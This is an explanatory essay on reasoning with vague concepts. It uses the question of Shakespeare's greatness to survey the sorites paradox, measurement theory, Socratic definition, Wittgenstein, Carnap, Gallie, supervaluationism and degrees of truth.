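# Reasoning with imprecise concepts: how questions about artistic greatness and other unmeasured qualities can have answers

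## What an imprecise concept is, and why it can seem to leave a question without an answer

An imprecise concept is one that people use without an exact definition or a unit of measurement. Health, creativity and artistic greatness are examples. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists study such concepts because many questions depend on them, and because it is not obvious that those questions have answers.

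One such question is whether Shakespeare was a greater writer than his contemporary, the unknown author of *King Leir*, an earlier play that Shakespeare reworked into *King Lear*. Most readers would say Shakespeare was. A common reply is that nobody can really say, since "greatness" has no definition and no instrument measures it. Orwell defended a similar view in *Lear, Tolstoy and the Fool* (1947), where he wrote that no evidence or argument can show that Shakespeare, or any other writer, is "good". He was discussing the novelist Leo Tolstoy, who thought *King Leir* much the better play. In *Tolstoy on Shakespeare* (1906), Tolstoy denied that Shakespeare was a great genius or "even an average author".

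A word can be loose in several ways, and the reply is stronger against some of them than against others.

### Vague words and borderline cases

A word is vague if it has borderline cases and no known sharp boundary. A borderline case is one to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the ordinary facts. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of a woman called Mary. Counting her siblings settles whether she has 11, but may not settle whether she has "many". Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, uses the word "bald". Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but some men fall in between, and no exact number of hairs marks the boundary. A vague word still has clear cases on both sides, so people aren't free to apply it however they like.

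The range of borderline cases has no sharp boundaries either. Twilight lies between day and night, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins.

The condition about knowing the facts is needed because many cases look borderline only until someone investigates. In the encyclopedia's example, a mother cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, so she works out his body mass index, which is his weight in kilograms divided by the square of his height in metres. If the result is marginal, she can check a weight chart, and then the ratio of fat to muscle. Philosophers call the boy a relative borderline case if some such method would settle the matter. If no possible method would, he is an absolute borderline case, and only cases of this kind make a word vague.

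"Great writer" looks vague by this test. Nearly everyone would count Shakespeare as a great writer, and a person who has written only shopping lists clearly isn't one. But if a playwright wrote two fine plays and a dozen dull ones, even a scholar who has read them all may still be unsure whether the playwright is great.

### What vagueness is not

An ambiguous word has separate meanings, such as "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning she has in mind, but she can't clear up vagueness that way. The word "child", in the sense of a young person, does not come to mean "anyone under eighteen" because she decides that it should. Égré, however, classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible readings are right next to each other, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm".

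A word can also be general, meaning that it covers many different things, without being imprecise. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers but has no borderline cases. So we can compare writers even though "writer" covers both poets and novelists.

Some words depend on several dimensions, or respects in which a thing can do well or badly. "Tall" depends only on height, while "intelligent" depends on several abilities. Both words can leave doubt about where to draw the line, but "intelligent" also leaves open which abilities matter and how to weigh them against one another. A verdict that depends on many dimensions can still be precise. A decathlon has ten events and an exact winner, because the athletes accept a points table in advance. Literature has no such table, and much of the quarrel over *King Lear* is about how much weight to give each quality. Tolstoy asked for an important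 subject, sincerity and sound craftsmanship. Orwell conceded that *Lear* is "not a very good play, as a play", being too long and too crowded, but objected that Tolstoy had hardly dealt with Shakespeare as a poet.

A concept can also depend on taste. Two diners who disagree about whether liquorice is delicious may each find the answer clear, so neither sees a borderline case. But taste and vagueness often occur together. Égré observes that a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old will draw the line for "old" at different ages, and that both may be entitled to do so.

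Mere ignorance is the easiest of these to mistake for vagueness. Orwell remarks that we do not know how much of the work attributed to Shakespeare he wrote. That question has an answer, or most of one, and a lost document could supply it. The same is true of the question of who wrote *King Leir*. When people confuse ignorance with vagueness, they stop looking for answers they believe do not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds unanswerable.

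The word "greatness", applied to writers, is vague and has many dimensions, and it probably depends partly on taste. The evidence about any particular writer may also be incomplete. A person who says "there is no answer" could be complaining about any of these problems.

### The sorites paradox

Vague words also produce a famous puzzle, the sorites paradox (from *soros*, Greek for "heap"), which tradition credits to Eubulides of Miletus, a contemporary of Aristotle. It is an argument by many tiny steps, each seemingly harmless, from a clear case of a word to an absurd application of it. With "bald" it runs:

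1. A man with no hair is bald.
2. If a man with *n* hairs on his head is bald, so is a man with one hair more.
3. Therefore a man with 500,000 hairs on his head is bald.

Line 1 is plainly true. Line 2 is hard to deny, because denying it seems to mean that a single hair can end a man's baldness. Applying line 2 half a million times takes us from line 1 to line 3, which is false. Philosophers have several rival accounts of what goes wrong.

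We can make the same argument about greatness. If we replace one word of *King Lear* with a duller one, the play is surely still great. We can repeat this until every speech is dull. If no single replacement ended the play's greatness, it seems the dull play must be great too. A sceptic may conclude that the word "great" is unfit for reasoning because it leads to this result.

### Scales, reliability and validity

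To assess the complaint that nobody can measure greatness, we need some terms from measurement theory. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) distinguished kinds of scale by what we can learn from their numbers. An ordinal scale ranks things, so it shows which of two things has more of a quality, but not how much more. His standard example is the hardness scale for minerals, where any other numbers that kept the minerals in the same order would work equally well.

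The size of a difference has meaning on a cardinal scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, since 68 is not twice 50. One length can be twice another because length has a true zero. Stevens called scales like Celsius "interval scales" and scales like those for length "ratio scales". Both are cardinal.

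Two more terms concern the quality of judgements. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent judgements give the same result. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe it as consistency over replications of a measurement procedure. When people do the scoring, differences among qualified raters count as a source of error, according to *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the testing standards co-written by the American Educational Research Association. Validity is the degree to which a judgement or score reflects the quality it is meant to track. According to *Validity*, another chapter of the same standards, it belongs to a particular interpretation of a score, not to the score alone. For example, ticket sales might be good evidence of a playwright's popularity but poor evidence of merit.

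High reliability does not guarantee validity. Edward Carmines and Richard Zeller, quoted in *Replicability. Politics and Poetics of Accountability, Validation and Legitimation*, imagine a yardstick that is marked as 36 inches long but is actually 40. Someone 60 inches tall will measure 54 inches every time, so the readings agree perfectly but are all wrong. Critics who ranked playwrights by the number of lines they wrote would also agree perfectly, but their ranking would clearly not be a ranking by greatness.

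### The sceptic's argument in three versions

People who doubt that the question about Shakespeare has an answer tend to conflate several arguments. These arguments rest on different premises, so refuting one may not refute the others.

The argument from definition:

1. A question has an answer only if someone can state exactly what its words mean.
2. Nobody can state exactly what "great writer" means.
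3. So the question whether Shakespeare was a greater writer than the author of *King Leir* has no answer.

Orwell came close to this argument when he dismissed theories of art like Tolstoy's because they depend on vague terms, such as "sincere" and "important", which anyone can interpret as he likes. Others have put it more generally. According to Varzi, Bertrand Russell held that logically valid reasoning is possible only in a precise language. The mathematician Émile Borel, whom Égré quotes, took the milder view that questions about whether "heap" applies are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". The argument depends on premise 1, the demand for definitions, which would rule out "Picasso was bald" as well as everything said about Shakespeare.

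The argument from measurement:

1. One thing has more of a quality than another only if there is a way to measure that quality in both.
2. There is no way to measure literary greatness.
3. So neither writer was greater than the other.

Scientists have had this dispute about human sensation. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee to consider whether it could be measured, and the members debated for seven years without agreeing. One of the 19 argued that any law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until somebody explained what adding sensations together would mean. Stevens, whose loudness scale was the committee's test case, thought the members really disagreed about the word "measurement". He proposed using it for any assignment of numerals to things by consistent rules, so that even a ranking would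 count.

His proposal reveals a weakness in the argument, which depends on what "measure" means. If it means measuring in units, premise 1 is false, because one mineral can be harder than another on a scale that has no unit. If a ranking is enough, premise 1 seems much more plausible, but premise 2 then means that nobody can rank writers even roughly, which the sceptic has not yet shown.

The argument from disagreement:

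1. If a question has an answer, informed people who consider it carefully will come to agree on that answer.
2. Informed people have considered Shakespeare's merit carefully for centuries and still disagree.
3. So the question has no answer.

Some eminent writers lend support to Premise 2. *Anti Bardolatry* recounts that Voltaire, Tolstoy, Bernard Shaw and Ludwig Wittgenstein all wrote against Shakespeare. They worked in different countries over two hundred years. Haste cannot explain Tolstoy's view, because he had read the plays repeatedly in Russian, English and German, and at seventy-five he reread them all with the same disgust.

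Still, the dissenters give the sceptic little support, because they think the question has an answer. Tolstoy thought that Shakespeare was a bad writer and that nearly everyone else had got it wrong. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a failed cryptocurrency company, made a cruder attack more recently. He called it statistically improbable that Shakespeare was a great writer, given how many more people have been born since, many of them better educated. *Thoughts on Shakespeare and Sam Bankman-Fried* reports this argument and replies that the matter is not subjective. Whether or not Bankman-Fried was joking, his argument also assumes this, because a claim can be improbable only if it can be true or false.

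Orwell's own view shifted. In *Tolstoy and Shakespeare*, Orwell (1941) called Tolstoy's attack largely unanswerable, yet refused to infer that there is no such thing as an aesthetic judgement. He concluded that there must be something good and durable in Shakespeare's plays because they had gone on pleasing millions of ordinary people. Six years later he wrote that survival is the only test of literary merit, and that survival is itself only an index of majority opinion.

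### Four kinds of question

People ask at least four kinds of question with a word like "great". All three arguments are worded as if there were only one kind, but an argument that succeeds against one may fail against another.

| Kind of question | With "bald" | With "great writer" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear case: does the word apply to this obvious example? | Was Picasso bald? | Was Shakespeare a great writer? |
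| Wide comparison: which of two widely separated things has more of the quality? | Was Picasso balder than the Count of Monte Cristo? | Was Shakespeare a greater writer than the author of *King Leir*? |
| Close comparison: which of two near rivals has more? | Which of two balding brothers is balder? | Was Shakespeare a greater writer than Dante? |
| Amount: exactly how much more? | How many hairs separate the brothers? | How many times greater than Dante was Shakespeare? |

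A vague word can have an exact comparative. Suppose, as Varzi does for simplicity, that baldness depends only on the number of hairs. Then counting hairs would settle exactly how bald someone is and which of two people is balder, although "bald" itself is vague and nobody can say where baldness stops. "Greater writer" is vague even as a comparison, because greatness has many dimensions and no agreed weights. This matters less when the gap between two writers is large. Even if we can't say whether Shakespeare or Dante was greater, we may still be able to say that Shakespeare was greater than a mediocre writer.

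The argument from measurement is strongest against questions of amount, because "three times as great" has no clear meaning without a unit. The argument is much weaker against comparisons between things that differ widely, where a rough ranking would be enough.

The sceptic can fairly object to this sorting, because calling a comparison "wide" already assumes that one side has far more of the quality. Tolstoy, who put *Leir* above *Lear*, would have rejected that judgement. Agreement among other readers shows reliability at best, and they could agree in the way that readings from the 40-inch yardstick agree. Tolstoy said almost exactly this when he put Shakespeare's fame down to an "epidemic suggestion" that German professors had started towards the end of the eighteenth century and that everyone else had caught. Orwell answered that the plays were still in print and on the stage two hundred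 years after Shakespeare's death, and that Tolstoy could not explain how they had lasted until the supposed epidemic began.

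## Whether a word must be defined before it can be used in an argument

The argument from definition assumes that a question has an answer only if someone can state exactly what its words mean. The classic source of this assumption is Plato's early dialogues, in which Socrates asks people who talk confidently about courage, piety or beauty to say what these things are.

### Socrates and the "Socratic fallacy"

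In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father over the death of a hired labourer and is sure that this is pious. Socrates asks him what one thing makes all pious things pious. *The Structure of the Euthyphro is as follows*, an outline of the dialogue, describes this kind of question, "What is F?", as Socrates' favourite. Euthyphro tries several answers, Socrates finds fault with each, and they part without a definition.

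The *Hippias Major* comes closer to art criticism. Socrates recalls praising some parts of speeches as beautiful and condemning others when someone asked how he could tell, and whether he could say what the beautiful is. He couldn't, and he went away angry with himself. In the *Meno* he says he can't know whether virtue is teachable without knowing what virtue is, just as a person who has no idea who Meno is can't know whether Meno is rich.

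Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, finds two principles in these passages: if you don't know what a virtue is, you can't know whether any particular thing is an example of it, and you can't know anything of substance about the virtue itself. If the same held for greatness, nobody without a definition could know that Shakespeare was great, or that greatness requires originality.

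In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach called this way of thinking a fallacy. He wrote, in a passage that Wolfsdorf quotes, that "we know heaps of things without being able to define the terms," and that a set of examples may explain a word better than a formal definition. But he thought a discussion needs some common ground. People who agree on examples can look for a criterion that fits them, and people who agree on a criterion can use it to test examples. If they agree on neither, they cannot even tell whether they mean the same thing by the word. Tolstoy rejected Shakespeare, the most famous example of a great writer, but he admired Homer, as most of Shakespeare's admirers do, so the two sides had some common ground.

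Several scholars have defended Socrates by reading him more narrowly. According to Gregory Vlastos and Gerasimos Santas, he thought that only an expert needs a definition, to settle hard cases such as whether to prosecute one's own father. On this view, an ordinary reader can recognise Shakespeare as a great writer without defining greatness, but might need a definition to rank him against Dante.

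Wolfsdorf doubts that the texts support this. Nothing in the *Hippias Major* suggests that the speeches were unusual, and Socrates would have had no reason to be angry with himself if he had thought he could judge the easy ones. Socrates also overturned ordinary judgements, such as the common Greek view that it is just to harm one's enemies. Other scholars have collected 32 passages in which Socrates seems to claim some ethical knowledge without a definition. Wolfsdorf accepts only five as genuine, none from a dialogue about definitions.

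In *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, Prior (1998) accepts that Plato put definition first but denies that this was a mistake. Plato's word for knowledge, *episteme*, implied that the knower could explain why what they knew was true. Without a general account of courage, nobody could know in this sense that a particular act was brave, but people could still use the act as an example when searching for one.

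None of these readings supports the sceptic, because Socrates' principle is about who *knows* the answer, while the sceptic's premise is about whether there *is* one. When Euthyphro failed to define piety, Socrates kept asking because he thought there was something to find. In the *Meno* he observes that a traveller with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there as surely as one who knows the way. A critic might likewise be right about Shakespeare without being able to give the explanation that Plato required.

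### The regress of definitions

Suppose we define a great writer as one whose works give lasting pleasure to informed readers. A sceptic can then ask for definitions of "lasting", "pleasure" and "informed", and then for definitions of the words in those definitions. The definitions must either go on for ever, lead back to a word we have already used, or stop at words nobody has defined.

Circular definitions may explain little, though unlike an endless series of definitions they can be completed. The philosopher George Dickie, for example, defined artists by their place in an "artworld", and defined an artworld as a framework in which artists present works of art to a public. Adajian (2012), in *Defining Art*, objects that this does little to show who artists are, or how art differs from other institutions with the same structure.

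*Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (Hauptli, 2014) describes the example of an undefined word that opens Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone goes shopping with a slip marked "five red apples". Wittgenstein considers how the shopkeeper knows what to do with the word "red", and replies that "explanations come to an end somewhere". The shopkeeper has learned to use the word and hands over the right apples.

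Bertrand Russell argued in *Vagueness* (1923) that no words are exact. This is a problem for a sceptic who says that definitions may stop only at exact words. Russell's examples included "red", which has doubtful shades, and the units of science. The metre was then the distance between two marks on a rod in Paris, but the marks had some width and the rod's temperature was never quite uniform. Physicists have since defined the metre using the speed of light, though every actual measurement still has a margin of error. If only exact words could give a question an answer, "Is this table longer than a metre?" would have no answer, even for a table three metres long. The sceptic's own premise would fail too, because it relies on the word "exact", which nobody has defined exactly.

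Defining a word does not necessarily make it exact. Adajian points out that something is a black cat if and only if it is black and a cat. That is a good definition, but both "black" and "cat" have borderline cases, so "black cat" has them too. Even a correct definition of "great writer" might leave the term as vague as before.

### How much precision a subject allows

If perfect exactness is too much to ask, we need some idea of how much is enough. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that different subjects call for different degrees of precision, a rule people still quote. In *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life*, a translation of the first book, he says it is as foolish to accept merely plausible arguments from a mathematician as to demand strict proofs from an orator. In ethics, he says, we should be content with conclusions that are true in outline and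 for the most part.

Aristotle observed that noble and just actions vary so much that they can seem to be matters of convention, which is close to what sceptics now say about art. But he found the same variety in good things generally, since wealth has ruined some people and courage has destroyed others. "Wealth is good for you" is therefore true only for the most part, but it doesn't follow that the benefits of wealth are a convention.

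Anyone can use the rule to excuse vagueness. An astrologer whose predictions are too loose to fail could say that astrology does not allow more precision. So we need a way to tell how much precision a subject allows, and the only one that seems to work is to try for more and see whether anything supports it. Suppose a critic sorts Shakespeare's plays into strong, middling and weak, and then puts all of them in strict order. A month later she does both again without looking at her notes. If the three groups come out much the same but the order inside each group has changed completely, her judgement supports the groups and not the order. This tests only reliability, since a prejudice can be stable too, but it does show when someone has made a judgement too precise.

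The limit on how precise a subject can be may also change. Before scientists built thermometers, people compared warmth only by touch, and someone might reasonably have said that the subject allowed nothing finer. An astrologer can appeal to that history too, but he would have to produce a comparable instrument. Aristotle's rule therefore protects a rough claim only if the claim has independent support.

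### Explaining a word by examples

People use words without defining them every day, and Wittgenstein tried to describe how. He asked his readers to look for something common to everything we call a game, including board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games. Many, but not all, are amusing. Many have winners, but a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it isn't competing with anybody. He found a network of overlapping similarities instead of one common feature, and called them "family resemblances" because build, features and eye colour overlap in the same way among members of a family. He also compared the concept to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres and doesn't need a single fibre running through its whole length.

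If "game" works like this, we explain it by giving examples and expecting the learner to apply the word to new cases. Streetlight, a contributor to an online philosophy forum, quotes the passage in which Wittgenstein denies that giving examples is a second-best method for people who can't find the definition. If I say that the ground was covered with plants, you would hardly say that I don't know what I am talking about until I define "plant".

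Wittgenstein was answering the logician Gottlob Frege, who had compared a concept to an area and held that an area without clear boundaries is not an area. Wittgenstein imagined standing with someone in a city square, pointing, and saying "Stand roughly there." The other person would know what to do without a chalk line, though one might be useful for a photograph. *Wittgenstein on accurate, precise and useful* (2014) records that he made the same point about lengths, noting that people could measure in paces before anyone declared that one pace equals 75 centimetres. He later asked whether it is inexact to give a joiner a table's width less precisely than to the nearest thousandth of an inch. Calling a measurement inexact is a complaint, which makes sense only if someone needed more precision.

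Wittgenstein may have been wrong that games have no single feature in common. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that to play any game is to try voluntarily to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for instance, could carry the ball to the hole by hand but agrees to use a club. Even if Suits's definition is right, it doesn't show that a word must be defined before it can be used, because people had correctly called golf a game for centuries before 1978.

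A more serious difficulty is that examples can be taken in different ways. *Aphorism 70-75*, a set of class notes on these passages, describes someone who points at a front yard and says that the ground looked roughly like this. The gesture does not settle in which respects the two places are alike. Similarly, two students might both learn "great writer" from Homer and Dante, but one might come to look for moral seriousness and the other for memorable verse. They will agree about many writers before they disagree about one. Their misunderstanding may stay hidden for years, whereas we can tell whether someone has understood "stand roughly there" by seeing where he stands.

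### What a vaguer claim gains and loses

Russell noticed that making a belief vaguer can make it more likely to be true. Someone who calls a man tall has a better chance of being right than someone who puts his height between 6 feet 2 inches and 6 feet 3 inches, because more possible heights would make the first belief true. Any man in that range is tall, so the precise belief implies the vague one, and a claim can't be more probable than another claim it implies.

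By the same reasoning, "Shakespeare was a great writer" is safer than "Shakespeare was the greatest writer who has ever lived", because a person could be confident of the first and unsure of the second. *Bertie puts his finger on it* quotes a lecture in which Russell made the stronger claim that what we feel sure of at the start is always vague, and that once we make it precise we no longer know whether it is true.

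A vague statement is more likely to be true, but it gives us less information. Russell's example was two glasses of water that look the same, one of which contains typhoid bacteria. "These are both glasses of clear water" is true, but it doesn't help a thirsty person choose between them. That takes a microscope and a more exact belief. *Russell and Vagueness* (Faulkner, 2003) quotes a comparison from Russell's *Analysis of Mind*, in which a vague thought is like a lump of putty thrown at a target, which will probably cover the bull's-eye along with everything else, and a precise thought is like a bullet. If the target is all fungi and the bull's-eye is mushrooms, the vague thought is not much use to a cook. Similarly, hearing that Shakespeare and Marlowe were both great doesn't help a theatre director who can afford only one production choose between them.

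Russell's rule needs a qualification. Critics have long complained, as Faulkner reports, that he confused vagueness with generality. "He is between 5 and 7 feet tall" has sharp limits, yet it is safer than "he is tall". So a belief is safe because it covers many possibilities, and vagueness adds nothing to that safety. A vague claim can be very risky. For example, "Shakespeare will be popular on Mars" is vague and probably false. Vagueness is useful because it lets people say that a man is tall without choosing a minimum height they could not justify.

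Russell held that logic needs a precise language, so he concluded that logic applies only to "an imagined celestial existence". But he also called it a great mistake to suppose that vague knowledge must be false, and logicians have since developed several ways of reasoning with vague words.

### Replacing the concept with an exact one

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of science, thought that we should often stop arguing about a vague concept and build a better one. He called this explication, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him describing as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) sets out Carnap's four requirements, which the new concept must meet well enough. It must be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most cases, and it must have explicit rules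 of use. It must also be fruitful, meaning that it allows people to state many general laws, and it should be simple.

Carnap's example was the replacement of "warmer", as judged by touch, with temperature. Whatever feels warmer usually has a higher temperature, thermometers supply the rules for applying the concept, and temperature appears in simple laws about gases. But on a winter morning a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature, and here most people would rather trust the thermometer. Pinder adds the more recent case of Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto. When astronomers found it, they could not say whether it was a tenth planet because "planet" had no accepted definition. In 2006 they adopted one, which excluded both Eris and Pluto.

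P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that a philosopher who does this has changed the subject, like someone who gives a physiology textbook to a person who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder shows the argument behind this comparison. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems to be making a mistake, so it seems to follow that the plate is really neither warm nor cold. If we talk only about temperature, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer settles the matter. But we still don't know where the reasoning about "warm" went wrong, or why it seemed convincing.

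Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, and that nobody blames a bacteriologist for using a microtome, which cuts very thin slices. The philosopher Patrick Maher answered that the comparison fails because the bacteriologist was not asking about pocketknives. This seems right, and it suggests that we can settle the dispute in a given case by looking at what the inquirer wanted. The astronomers wanted a useful classification, so a new concept of "planet" served them. A person who asks whether Shakespeare was a greater writer than whoever wrote *King Leir* wants to know about greatness. Telling her that Shakespeare's plays have gone through more editions answers a different question, even though the answer is exact.

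Maher thought that exact concepts could still help answer the old question, by analogy. If the writers we are sure were great have gone through many editions, and the ones we are sure were bad have gone through few, that is some reason to trust the count of editions when we are unsure about a writer. Pinder points out that this argument keeps both concepts in use, so it avoids Strawson's objection to replacing one with the other.

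However, somebody has to check that the exact measure matches the vague word, and can do so only by using the vague word. Strawson similarly argued that when philosophers design new concepts to stay close to old ones, most of the clarification comes from explaining how the two are related. The sceptic cannot easily explain why people can see that "has written the most lines" is a bad definition of "great writer", and that "has written works that reward rereading" is a better one. They could not see this if they needed a definition to understand the word.

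### Contested concepts

The remaining worry is that people who share the word "great" may not share a concept. W. B. Gallie took up a similar problem in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He argued that some concepts give rise to endless but genuine disputes about their proper use. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life.

Gallie explained the idea with an imaginary sport similar to skittles. Each team has its own style, with one relying on speed and another on direction. There are no points or judges. "The champions" are the team that plays best, and each team's supporters believe theirs does. The word has five features here. People use it to praise an achievement. The achievement has several parts. People can rank the importance of those parts differently. Nobody can predict what will count as excellent play in new conditions. Each side also knows that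 others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs. Gallie found all five features in "art", since critics have variously emphasized the work, the audience's response, the artist's aim and the tradition.

He raised the objection that one group of supporters might mean "best at fast bowling" and another "best at straight bowling", in which case both could be right and they would have no real disagreement. To rule this out, he added two conditions. All sides must derive their style from an exemplar, a model they all accept as showing how to play. It must also be plausible that their rivalry maintains or improves the quality of play. *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* (2014) develops the first condition into a theory of meaning, on which a word like "art" gets its reference from an exemplary phenomenon. Two critics who describe art differently can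 then still be talking about the same thing, as a medieval cook and a modern chemist both talk about water.

Gallie admitted that art fits the first condition badly, because there have been many independent artistic traditions. His reply is therefore more convincing when we compare Shakespeare with the author of *King Leir*, who also wrote for the London stage, than when we compare him with a fifteenth-century Japanese playwright.

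*Verbal Disputes* (David Chalmers, 2011) also describes a direct test of whether a dispute is verbal, which is to forbid the disputed word and see whether any disagreement is left. If Tolstoy and Orwell could not use "great" and "good", they could agree that *King Lear* is overcrowded, but they would still disagree about how much its poetry makes up for that and whether people who love the play have been taken in. So their dispute was not merely verbal. A sceptic may say that only a difference of attitude remains. Gallie accepted that attitudes play a part, but he thought that a good argument could have force even for people it did not convert. For example, a fine display of fast bowling might worry another team's most loyal fans and win over a wavering one, who would then have changed sides for a reason. Gallie also warned that people who treat a rival use of a word as perverse or lunatic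 tend to underestimate their opponents, and Tolstoy's theory of an epidemic suggestion seems a fair example.

Gallie conceded to the sceptic that no general principle can decide between two teams that excel in different ways. The same may be true of two great writers. But the supporters in his example disagree only about the order of importance of the teams' merits. A team that bowled more slowly and less straight than another, with no other merit to make up for it, would not be champions under any order. *King Leir* is not quite so easy to dismiss, because Tolstoy thought it had more natural motives and a better ending than *King Lear*.

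## How definite conclusions follow from words without sharp boundaries

Some sentences containing a vague word are true wherever we draw the word's boundary, just as a team that is worse in every respect loses however we rank the merits. We can accept these sentences without choosing a boundary, and logicians have used them to explain how we can reason with vague words. The sorites paradox seems to threaten this explanation, because if valid steps using a vague word can take us from a truth to a falsehood, we can't safely use that word to draw any conclusion.

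### The sorites paradox in formal terms

Let G(*n*) mean that *King Lear* is still great after someone has replaced *n* of its words with duller ones, and let N be the number of words in the play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) distinguishes three main versions of the argument. The first takes the steps one at a time:

1. G(0).
2. If G(0), then G(1).
3. If G(1), then G(2), and so on up to: if G(N − 1), then G(N).
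4. Therefore G(N).

The only rule it needs is modus ponens, which takes us from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q". The second version replaces the long list of steps with one general premise: for every *n*, if G(*n*), then G(*n* + 1). The third starts from two claims that seem beyond dispute:

1. G(0).
2. Not G(N).
3. Therefore there is some *n* for which G(*n*) is true and G(*n* + 1) is not.

This reasoning looks sound, since a series that begins with a great play and ends with a dull one must change somewhere. But it seems to imply that changing a single word stopped the play from being great.

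The paradox's argument also works in reverse. We can start from the dull version, restore one word at a time, and "prove" that the original was never great. Anyone who accepts both arguments must say that the play is both great and not great at every stage. The philosophers Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler avoided this contradiction by accepting only the arguments that deny a quality, and they concluded that words like "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing.

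Most philosophers think instead that the argument is flawed. The logician George Boolos, cited in the encyclopedia's *Vagueness*, gave a separate reason to distrust the general premise: it implies that if the untouched play is great, so is the wholly dull one, which nobody would accept. But in standard logic, denying the premise commits us to the conclusion of the third version. The main theories of vagueness differ in how they deal with that conclusion.

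### Drawing the line in every acceptable place

A sharpening makes a vague word exact while respecting its clear cases. Supervaluationists hold that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Fine gave the classic defence of this view in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). He called it a principle of non-pedantry, because "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means."

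Suppose that a novelist's greatness depends only on how many excellent novels she has written, and that nobody disputes which novels are excellent. Adams has written ten, Brown three, Clark two and Davis none. Suppose also that "great novelist" has three admissible sharpenings, which require at least two, three or four excellent novels. A sharpening that required eleven would be inadmissible because it would exclude Adams, who is a clear case. In the table, an "if" sentence is false on a sharpening only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

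| Sentence | At least two | At least three | At least four | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams is great | True | True | True | True |
| Brown is great | True | True | False | Open |
| Clark is great | True | False | False | Open |
| Davis is great | False | False | False | False |
| Brown is great or Brown is not great | True | True | True | True |
| If Clark is great, so is Brown | True | True | True | True |
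| If Brown is great, so is Clark | True | False | True | Open |
| Clark is great and Brown is not | False | False | False | False |
| Someone on the list is great and the next one down is not | True | True | True | True |

Brown and Clark are both borderline cases, but "if Clark is great, so is Brown" is true. Any admissible sharpening of "great" that includes Clark must also include Brown, because Brown has everything that would qualify Clark and one more excellent novel. Fine called such truths penumbral, after the penumbra, or half-shadow, in which borderline cases lie. Two of his own examples are that if Herbert is to count as bald, so must a man with fewer hairs, and that if sociology is to count as a science, so must psychology.

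Penumbral truths let people draw firm conclusions about doubtful cases. Suppose an editor is compiling a guide to all the great novelists. She may reasonably include both Brown and Clark, neither, or Brown alone, but not Clark alone.

The reasoning depends on everyone ranking Brown above Clark. Kennedy's *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* describes the rule linguists impose for this purpose. If one sharpening puts *x* inside a word's range and *y* outside, no other sharpening does the reverse. The rule is plausible for "tall", but literary greatness has many dimensions. If we also treat different weightings of a novelist's merits as sharpenings, some may put Clark first. The conditional then holds only for pairs of writers whose order is the same on every weighting.

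The last row of the table is the supervaluationist's answer to the sorites. Every sharpening has a cut-off, so the general premise that one small step never makes a difference is false on all of them. But different sharpenings put the cut-off in different places, so no particular step is false on all of them. Supervaluationists therefore accept that there is a last great novelist on the list, but deny that any particular novelist is definitely the last.

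Many people find this hard to accept, since a claim that something exists is normally true because of a particular example. "Brown is great or Brown is not great" is odd in the same way, since it is true although neither half is true. Fine compared this with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone to the river bank to fish. "John went to the bank" is true on one reading and false on the other, but "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both, as long as we read "bank" the same way both times. The philosopher Michael Tye objected that a sentence does not become true merely because it would be true if we made it precise. That may be a good objection to the supervaluationist's definition of truth, but it matters less to the editor, who can rely on a sentence that holds wherever we draw the line, whether or not we call it true.

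### Degrees of truth

Degree theorists think truth comes in degrees, from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). "Adams is great" might be true to degree 1, and "Brown is great" only to some degree between 0 and 1.

On this view, the sorites paradox arises because many small losses of truth add up. Suppose a play has 1,000 words, and replacing each word lowers the degree to which "the play is great" is true by 0.001. A common rule, due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, gives "if P, then Q" the value 1 when Q is at least as true as P, and otherwise 1 minus the difference between their degrees of truth. Each step of the sorites is then true to degree 0.999. We accept every step because 0.999 is so close to 1, but after 1,000 steps the degree to which "the play is great" is true has fallen from 1 to 0.

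Degree theorists disagree about what is wrong with the sorites argument. If an argument is valid when completely true premises guarantee a completely true conclusion, the sorites is valid, but some of its premises are not completely true. Kenton Machina proposed instead that a valid argument's conclusion must be at least as true as its least true premise. By that standard, individual steps of the sorites are invalid. After 500 replacements, "the play is great" is true to degree 0.5 and the next conditional to degree 0.999, but the conclusion is true only to degree 0.499.

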